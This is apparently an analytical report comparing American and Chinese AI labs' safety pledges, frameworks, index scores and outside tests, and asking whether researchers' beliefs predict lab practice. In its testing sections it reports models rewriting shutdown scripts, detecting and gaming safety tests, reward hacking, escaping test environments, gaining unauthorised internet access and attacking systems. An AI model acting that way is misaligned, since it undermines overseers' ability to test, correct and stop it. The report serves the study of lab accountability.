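On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four American companies (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI), four European ones (Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Mistral and Synthesia), Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted Sakana AI.

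Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese company. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed either.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

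The Paris signatories named loss of control as a risk, which neither the Seoul signatories nor the Chinese companies had done. But they promised less about stopping than the Seoul signatories, who committed in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. In 2026 the Paris signatories promised to have an off switch, without committing to use it in any particular situation.

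### What a safety framework contains

The safety framework is the part of the Seoul commitments that outsiders can check most easily. Google DeepMind's, in version 3.1 of April 2026, is a typical example, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of it shows how one is supposed to work:

1. The company identifies ways in which a model could cause severe harm. They include helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assisting cyberattacks, manipulating people and automating AI research.
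2. For each danger it describes a "critical capability level", the ability at which a model would pose a risk of severe harm. An alert threshold set slightly lower gives staff time to prepare.
3. Staff test models for early signs of these abilities.
4. If a model reaches a critical level, the company strengthens its safeguards against misuse and theft. It recommends stricter security for a model that could automate AI research than for one that could help with a cyberattack.
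5. Staff write a safety case, and the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

Labs also define severe harm differently. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's starts at just over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A biological attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's. A lower threshold is a sign of greater care only if the lab acts when a model crosses it.

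Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025, at the same conference as the revised pledge. It covers the same basic steps, from identifying risks to deciding who is responsible for them. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The two organisations also used it to assess 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign. According to AI Frontiers, Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests with software from the British AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark saw the results as a sign that Chinese and Western methods were converging.

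The Chinese framework is a guideline for developers in general, so it doesn't commit any company to anything. But its existence means Chinese companies without their own frameworks can't blame a lack of expertise or of a local example.

### Who has kept the Seoul commitments

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. But the number of companies with safety frameworks was growing. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

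The table shows where the nine companies in the AI Safety Index stood in June 2026. The information comes from the Future of Life Institute, except for the latest version of Anthropic's policy, which comes from Anthropic. The last column covers the Paris Call.

| Lab | Signed at Seoul | Latest framework | In operation | Signed Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) | Mostly | Yes |
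| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Partly | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Partly | No |
| Meta | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Mostly | No |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Partly | No |
| Mistral | Yes | None | – | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | None | – | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | – | No |
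| DeepSeek | No | None | – | No |

All five American-owned signatories had published a framework. Mistral, which is French, and Z.ai, which is Chinese, still had not done so 16 months after the deadline. The divide could as easily be between American and non-American companies as between Western and Chinese ones, and with only two companies missing a framework, it may not be national at all. Both are also much smaller than most of the others, and writing and running a framework takes specialist staff.

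The column on operation is less reliable than the rest. Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to the institute's questionnaire, and no published audit confirms it.

A published framework can also fall short of what the company promised at Seoul. The signatories agreed to stop if they could not keep risks below their thresholds, but xAI wrote in its framework that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

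Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have dedicated safety teams, as the first of the Chinese promises requires. The index's reviewers also thought Alibaba Cloud was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The other promises are too vague, or concern matters too hidden, for outsiders to check, so Z.ai may have kept every promise it made in Beijing while breaking the main one it made in Seoul.

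### The retreat from pausing

A lab can lose its place in the market by keeping a promise to stop building or releasing a model, while publishing a promised document takes some staff time. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its pledge had been the best known. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards that more capable models would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*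 quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy now separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do regardless of others. It recommends that developers across the industry be able to argue convincingly that their products won't make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises less, such as maintaining its existing protections against help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. The policy's contents page lists an appendix on "commitments related to competitors", and the index's reviewers described what remains of the pledge as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors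 do.

Anthropic also added some obligations. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and roughly once a year it will pay an outside reviewer to check whether it has followed its own procedures. If it wants to go ahead with a model mainly because the model adds little to the risk competitors already create, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve.

The company gave several reasons for the change:

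- It had hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, and this had not happened.
- If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the company's blog post, which Shapero (2026) quotes in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.
- It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement that Firstpost reported.
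- A board member preferred more flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The second reason is the most important. If one lab pauses while others continue, the total risk falls only if the risk of its own next model causing a catastrophe is greater than the extra risk from other labs once it falls behind and loses its influence over them. Anthropic now expects the risk from other labs to be larger, at least in some circumstances, and for most of a lab's history that may be right. But the old pledge applied only when the company's models had become too capable for its safeguards, which is when the risk from its own next model would be highest. In the company's defence, the risk from other labs might be high then too, since their models would probably be about as capable and less well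 guarded.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. One of the index's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

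The Seoul signatories said their approaches could evolve as long as they explained the changes in public, and Anthropic might reply that it changed its policy openly. But that clause seems meant for better methods of assessing risk, and using it to drop the promise to stop would leave little of the original commitment. Outsiders can't rely much on a pledge that a company can rewrite before it has to act on it. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026.

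The reviewers also warned of a race to the bottom. Suppose that eight labs each add half a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of four points. Each lab can truthfully say that if it stopped alone, 3.5 points would remain. If all eight continue for that reason, the risk stays at four points.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed for competitors' behaviour ten months before Anthropic did. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models, but it must announce the change, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and remain more protective than those companies. It kept a rule that it must halt development at the highest level of capability until it has adequate safeguards. According to one of the index's reviewers, Google DeepMind went further and in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its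 framework. Meta also retreated from its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. This is very different from the pause they gave up, and no company has offered to go first. It also makes countries harder to compare, because the conduct of American labs now depends partly on what they expect Chinese labs to do. If Z.ai and DeepSeek had published frameworks and kept to them, Anthropic would have had a weaker case for giving up its pledge.

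### What a promise reveals

A lab may make a safety promise because its leaders fear a catastrophe, want to look responsible, or expect a law and want to adapt to it early or help shape it. A signature alone doesn't show which of these motives a lab had. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed at Seoul, including the highest and lowest scorers.

What labs do after making a promise is better evidence of their motives than the promise itself. Leaders who fear a catastrophe would probably keep the demanding parts of a promise even when nobody compels them. Those who care about appearances would probably sign readily, then neglect whatever is demanding or hard for outsiders to see. Those preparing for a law would probably do the most when the law is close, and only what it will require.

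Mistral fits the second description best. It signed the Seoul commitments, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Paris Call, but had published no framework by June 2026. Nine months before the Paris meeting, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was still playing down extreme risks. The company then accepted an invitation from its country's president to sign a declaration that names loss of control as a risk. Mensch may have changed his mind, but refusing would have been awkward whatever he believed.

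Meta's record looks more like preparation for legal requirements. It refused to sign the European code, submitted no report under the G7's voluntary scheme for disclosing safety practices, and was not among the Paris signatories. Yet in April 2026, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, it published a much fuller framework with a chapter on loss of control. Personal alarm is unlikely to explain the change, given Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about AI doom, and the company's lawyers may have influenced the framework more than his opinions did.

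The case that belief drives safety practice is strongest at Anthropic, which made its pledge eight months before the Seoul summit, when no law required it. According to GovAI, such voluntary policies later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic now keeps two documents. One, written to comply with those laws, covers harms such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The other, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers risks on the scale of threats to human existence. If Anthropic cared only about the law, it could have dropped the second document when it wrote the first.

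Anthropic kept the promises that required staff time but gave up the one that could have made it lose its lead. It did this in the same year that Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe at about 25%. He may sincerely think that staying at the frontier is the safest course. Either way, Anthropic did not keep the promise that followed most directly from his high estimate of the risk. Elon Musk's estimates are also high, and xAI has not specified in its framework who decides on a release.

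Z.ai has signed more than any other Chinese lab: the Seoul commitments, the Chinese pledge and, through its chief executive, the call to prohibit superintelligence. Its founder, Jie Tang, also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual. These signatures required little of the company, and it has not written the one document it promised to publish, a safety framework. Z.ai may have signed for appearances, or it may be sincerely worried but have few safety staff and regulators who ask for something else. A shortage of staff is becoming a weaker excuse now that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have published a framework that Z.ai could adapt.

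## What labs do: safety assessments, tests and spending

To judge what labs do, outsiders have to rely on incomplete evidence. It comes in four main kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Published documents, such as a report on a model's tests. The lab decides what goes in, so a careful lab that publishes little can look just like a careless one.
- Answers to questionnaires. Someone else chooses the questions, which sometimes brings out an awkward fact, but the lab can decline to answer or give answers that nobody can check.
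- Outside tests of models. Testers don't have to take the lab's word for anything, but they measure the product rather than the care that went into it. A model can pass a test of dangerous abilities because it is weak, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.
- Costly acts, such as delaying a release. A lab that gives up revenue or a lead over its rivals probably has a serious reason. That reason may have little to do with safety, however, if a government ordered the delay or the product wasn't ready.

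### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on documents and questionnaires for its AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers how a company tests its current flagship model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test it too.
- Current harms (9) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
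- Safety frameworks (4) covers the quality of the company's published framework.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

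The staff also sent each company 35 questions in April. xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began.

Seven specialists in machine learning or AI governance then each graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise. They graded against fixed standards rather than ranking the companies, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score.

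| Lab | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
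| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

An F in the table can stand for a score above zero. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average 0.12 if every F counted as zero. Its overall score is higher, so at least one reviewer must have given it some credit in a domain it failed.

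Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, only Meta's overall grade has risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen.

On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta, xAI and Mistral, and one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the two Chinese companies failed risk assessment, in which even xAI got a D-.

The result on current harms comes partly from benchmarks, on which the reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud did better than expected, and partly from harm linked to other companies' products. The reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of children, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. For Alibaba Cloud, they mentioned an AI agent that had acted without permission, but they thought the company had handled it properly. These comparisons may make the Chinese companies look better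 than they should, because American courts and newspapers probably expose more such cases than Chinese ones do.

The failing grades on risk assessment mean the companies gave reviewers almost nothing to assess. OpenAI did best in this domain because it tested for the widest range of dangers and used a variety of outside testers. One reviewer also praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their users.

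Even the leading companies left large gaps. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. These trials measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, for example by giving one group the model and another only a search engine. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered payment to their outside testers.

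### Objections to the index

The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk, and some of its reviewers are well known for warning about it. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that several lab leaders signed. Another, Zeng Yi, has given similar warnings in China. Reviewers who see the danger as extreme may grade every lab harshly, which would lower all the scores but not necessarily change their order.

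The choice of indicators is a more serious problem for comparing belief with practice. Companies can earn credit for endorsing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, and for having leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The index therefore partly measures stated belief, so its scores would tend to rise with belief even if belief had no effect on how labs treat their models. These two indicators probably have a modest effect, since they belong to a domain that makes up only a sixth of the overall score. But the reviewers also graded companies on their strategy for existential safety, and a company whose leaders dismiss that danger is unlikely to have such a strategy.

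The index also rewards disclosure, which lowers Chinese labs' scores in particular. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those 31 had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

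The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count may also include many small variants of the same model, which a lab might reasonably not test separately. Without a similar count for Western labs, the 3.6% doesn't show how far the two groups differ. Even so, nine results at launch from nine companies is very few.

Chinese companies must submit security assessments to regulators before launching some services, and the public doesn't see them. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so the missing tests for catastrophic risk may not be in those assessments. If a Chinese lab privately tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, it probably does so voluntarily.

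Language could be another source of bias. The institute says its staff used the same search methods for every company, but doesn't say which languages they searched in. Staff who searched mostly in English would miss things that Chinese companies publish only in Chinese or only on WeChat. The institute tried to reduce this disadvantage by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, but acknowledged that a fair comparison between Chinese and American companies was still difficult. Language can't explain xAI's low scores, though, because its documents are in English.

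Small differences in score mean little because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If four reviewers graded a domain and one changed their grade by a full letter, the domain score would move by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. That overall change is much larger than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but far smaller than the 1.34 gap between Anthropic and Meta.

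### Outside tests of models

Concordia AI runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, using benchmarks and red-teaming to assess misuse and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* covers the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which compared models from 15 developers. The report scored the strength of each model's safeguards from 0 to 100, with 40% of the models above 80 and 20% below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models stayed above 80 on every test.

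The two best performers were American, but another American lab, Google, did less well. Most models did worse on honesty. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to address. A company can add a filter that blocks questions about pathogens without changing the model itself, but it has to change how it trains the model to make it honest or keep it from resisting shutdown.

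Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the finding that safeguards against misuse had improved, because risk can rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards block a larger share of attempts. Suppose one model can help with 10 of 100 dangerous tasks and its safeguards block 80% of attempts, leaving two tasks possible. If its successor can help with 50 tasks and blocks 90% of attempts, five remain possible.

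### A closer look at DeepSeek

DeepSeek failed four of the six domains in the index, but it later commissioned the most detailed outside test of a Chinese model described here. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They also tested it with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can add when it offers a model as an online service.

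They found that:

- The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and might make tasks such as solving problems in a laboratory experiment easier for people without much training.
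- Without guardrails, it rewrote the script that would have shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, the figure was 12%.
- When attackers adapted their methods to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to such attacks by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area.
- It was much safer than its predecessor. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

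The better figures apply when customers use the model through an online service with guardrails, and the worse ones apply when anyone downloads the open-weight model and runs it without guardrails.

DeepSeek paid for the assessment, although the two organisations agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. A tester that hopes for more work still has some reason to be tactful, and the same concern applies to the testers that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay. The unflattering results suggest that DeepSeek had little influence on the report. But the number in the model's name suggests that it was released on 13 August, and the assessment came out on 26 November. If that release date is right, the assessment shows that DeepSeek was willing to let outsiders publish bad news, but not that it waited for their results before releasing the model.

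### Models that recognise tests

Concordia AI also warned that the models often showed signs of recognising that they were being tested, including on the shutdown benchmark. The 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the situation as fiction and play a rebellious machine.

This problem is growing among Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found test awareness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and an earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. If models behave better when they recognise a test, earlier comparisons would have overstated how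 safe American models were relative to Chinese ones. Part of the recent improvement in Chinese models' results could also come from recognising tests rather than from safer behaviour.

### Tests by government institutes

State institutes also test models. In July 2025, the Chinese think tank CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Jeffrey Ding now says he missed CAICT's detailed assessments of coding models and so wrongly thought its tests had narrowed largely to hallucinations. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found in late 2025 that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

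CAICT's tests also reflect the breadth of *anquan*. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and called this a new content security risk. A Chinese "safety" rating may therefore depend partly on political content, so outsiders can't use it to measure catastrophic risk without looking at the individual tests.

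Western models aren't secure either. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British AI Security Institute reported weaknesses in every system it tested, although safeguards were improving and some were much stronger than others.

Tests of released models don't cover what labs do with AI in private. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. All four are American-owned, but the absence of Chinese labs from a pilot by an American organisation is little evidence of whether they would have agreed to take part.

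### Safety staff

Neither the index nor the outside tests directly measure how much labs invest in safety. The only headcount for Chinese labs is an estimate by CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, that the main companies each have 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a Chinese AI safety community and teach courses that lab employees often attend, so they may be well informed. But they were also seeking donations and investment to place their own staff in the labs, which gave them a reason to emphasise a shortage of safety staff.

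Lab employees said that project leaders prefer to have senior researchers work on making models more capable, and that slower development is widely seen as too great a disadvantage. One result is that labs check training tasks poorly. Xiaomi published a set of tasks it had used to train its MiMo model, and two-thirds of them leaked information through their records of past code changes. A model that earns rewards by finding leaked answers learns to look for shortcuts rather than solve the problem. Concordia AI saw some of this tendency in its DeepSeek test, when models searched for answers directly or exploited flaws in the test environment.

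ByteDance has announced a larger effort. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The team will train models to be safer, build tools to monitor them and seek independent tests. Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) adds that the team covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the safety of AI agents, so its work goes beyond content control.

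If ByteDance had 5 to 10 such staff before, ten more would double or triple the number. The state-backed newspaper The Paper called Seed the first Chinese frontier lab with a standalone safety and alignment department. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received credit in the index for their safety teams, but this is compatible with The Paper's claim because a team can be part of another department.

A department's name can be misleading, however. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a separate unit that ByteDance set up in August. It grew out of a data team, and its reported work is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for the company's models. Counting all its employees as safety staff would greatly overestimate ByteDance's investment in safety.

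Comparing safety staffing between countries requires each lab's number of safety researchers and its total staff, with the same definition of safety work. Ten safety researchers in a lab of 200 people are the same share as 100 in a lab of 2,000, but the larger group can test far more. Labs also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Future of Life Institute left that spending out of its index.

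### Computing power

Seed says it will give its new team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams receive. That would be an unusually strong commitment. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, and Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

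Chinese labs also have less computing power. Lawfare reports that nearly every AI researcher its authors met in China complained about the shortage. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe conversations at the Shanghai conference in which several people argued that American chip restrictions leave labs with fewer resources for safety testing, and that such labs are more likely to cut corners.

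Chinese companies want the restrictions lifted, so they have an interest in making this argument. It may still be partly true, since thorough tests of AI agents can take a lot of computing power. But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why a lab fails to publish the results of tests it has already run, or to say who can stop a release. Graylin also found, perhaps more importantly, that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

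### Safety research

Papers are easier to count than staff, but they are a poor measure of how much labs invest in safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found that papers on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship averaged nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024, up from six a month over the previous seven months. Alignment was the most popular subject, and relatively few papers tried to explain how frontier models work internally.

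The growth is evidence of interest among Chinese researchers. But most of the 11 groups that led this work were at universities, which don't decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model. ByteDance's responsible AI team was one of the exceptions, and the researchers behind its relevant papers worked in the United States. A count by country could therefore attribute work done in the United States to China, or university work to companies.

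### Models held back

Several Chinese labs have recently accepted trade-offs to limit what their models can do. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had limited Kimi's offensive cyber capabilities. Two months before the October report, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British testing environment.

In a staged release, a lab gives some users access before others, or releases some abilities before others, and watches for problems. This matters most for open-weight models, which a lab can't recall. But a lab that holds back the weights loses a selling point, at least for a while. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers promote their open-weight models partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence.

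MiniMax has described its reasons in the most detail. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company found its new M4 model could break published encryption schemes that had no known break. The model also discovered serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined several weaknesses to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its defences, left some abilities out of the public version and offered them only to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions.

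MiniMax does not fit well with the idea that labs take more care when they are more worried about catastrophe. Its prospectus showed little concern about catastrophe, but less than a year later the company seems to have become more careful because of what its model did in tests. The same may happen at other labs, whatever their leaders believed beforehand.

Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. The labs may also have been responding to the government. Graylin and his colleagues note that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models in July, and by late October Concordia AI was writing about new controls. Restricting M4's most powerful abilities to domestic institutions would make sense under such rules even if nobody at MiniMax feared a catastrophe. However, lab leaders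 told Graylin in July that they had faced no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights.

DeepSeek has moved in the same direction, at least in writing. Around the beginning of December, it published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. It had no such framework when the index came out. The policy will involve a sacrifice only if DeepSeek delays or restricts a model because of it.

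American labs have held models back as well. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human guidance. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The restrictions on Mythos are evidence of Anthropic's caution, but the suspension of Fable 5 shows only that the government was worried. Anthropic also lost money by giving up a Pentagon contract rather than allowing unrestricted use of its models, although that dispute was over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not extinction.

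### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI went further in one respect by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

The eleven-day pause lasted about 3% of a year, a significant but bearable delay for a company in a close race. OpenAI paused in response to a failure, not as a precaution, and did so two months after another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI responds to incidents than that it prevents them.

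### Comparing labs at the same level of capability

Timing complicates any comparison of these acts between countries, because labs have mostly held models back once they became good at hacking, and the best American models reached that point first. Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Kimi K3 roughly six months behind the best American models. Anthropic had described Mythos's hacking abilities by April 2026, and MiniMax announced its restrictions on M4 eight months later, in December.

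If Chinese labs take similar precautions when their models reach a similar level, a comparison on a single date will make them look less careful than they are. The latest index only covers evidence up to 3 June, before any of the Chinese restrictions described here. A delay in capability can't explain the whole difference, though, because American labs were publishing safety tests for models much weaker than those Chinese labs release today.

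## Whether beliefs predict practice: the test

If labs took more care where researchers worry more, Chinese labs would have higher safety scores than American ones, and American and European labs would have similar scores, but neither is true. The table compares the regional medians for extinction risk from the survey by Grace and colleagues with the average scores in the AI Safety Index, counting Google DeepMind as American.

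| Country of labs | Median extinction estimate in the region | Labs | Mean score | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10% (Asia) | 3 | 0.74 | 0.47–0.88 |
| United States | 5% (North America) | 5 | 1.78 | 0.65–2.66 |
| France | 5% (Europe) | 1 | 0.33 | – |

The American labs score more than twice as high as the Chinese ones on average, although researchers' median estimate of catastrophic risk is half as high in their region. If each lab is assigned its region's median, the correlation between belief and score is −0.47.

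A negative correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. There are 84 ways to pick three labs out of nine, and in 10 of them (12%) the three labs score as low as the Chinese ones or lower. The scores therefore don't support the prediction, and they are only weak evidence that more worry goes with less care.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese labs depends on what the reviewers graded. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, with an F as zero, the American labs average 1.78 for risk assessment and the Chinese labs average zero. For current harms, where the grade depends less on what a company discloses, the averages are nearly equal, at 1.48 for the American labs and 1.37 for the Chinese labs. The prediction implies that Chinese labs should be well ahead, so it fails in both domains.

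On the other survey question, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in every regional group, so it can't predict the differences in scores, which range from 0.33 to 2.66.

The 10% figure is also seriously in doubt, because most of the Asian-educated respondents probably worked outside Asia. If researchers working in China are less worried than those working in the United States, as some of the interviews suggest, the same scores would fit the prediction.

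### How much of the variation lies between countries

National belief is the same for every lab in a country, so it can't explain more of the variation in scores than country does. This upper limit is easy to calculate.

The nine scores average 1.274. Squaring each lab's distance from that average and adding up the results gives 5.72, the total variation. The part that lies between countries comes from replacing each lab's score with its country's mean:

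5 × (1.784 − 1.274)² + 3 × (0.740 − 1.274)² + 1 × (0.330 − 1.274)² = 3.05.

Country therefore accounts for 3.05 ÷ 5.72, or 53%, of the variation. Grouping DeepMind with Mistral as European nearly halves that share, to 1.70 ÷ 5.72, or 30%. The European mean rises from 0.33 to 1.17, and the American mean falls slightly to 1.73.

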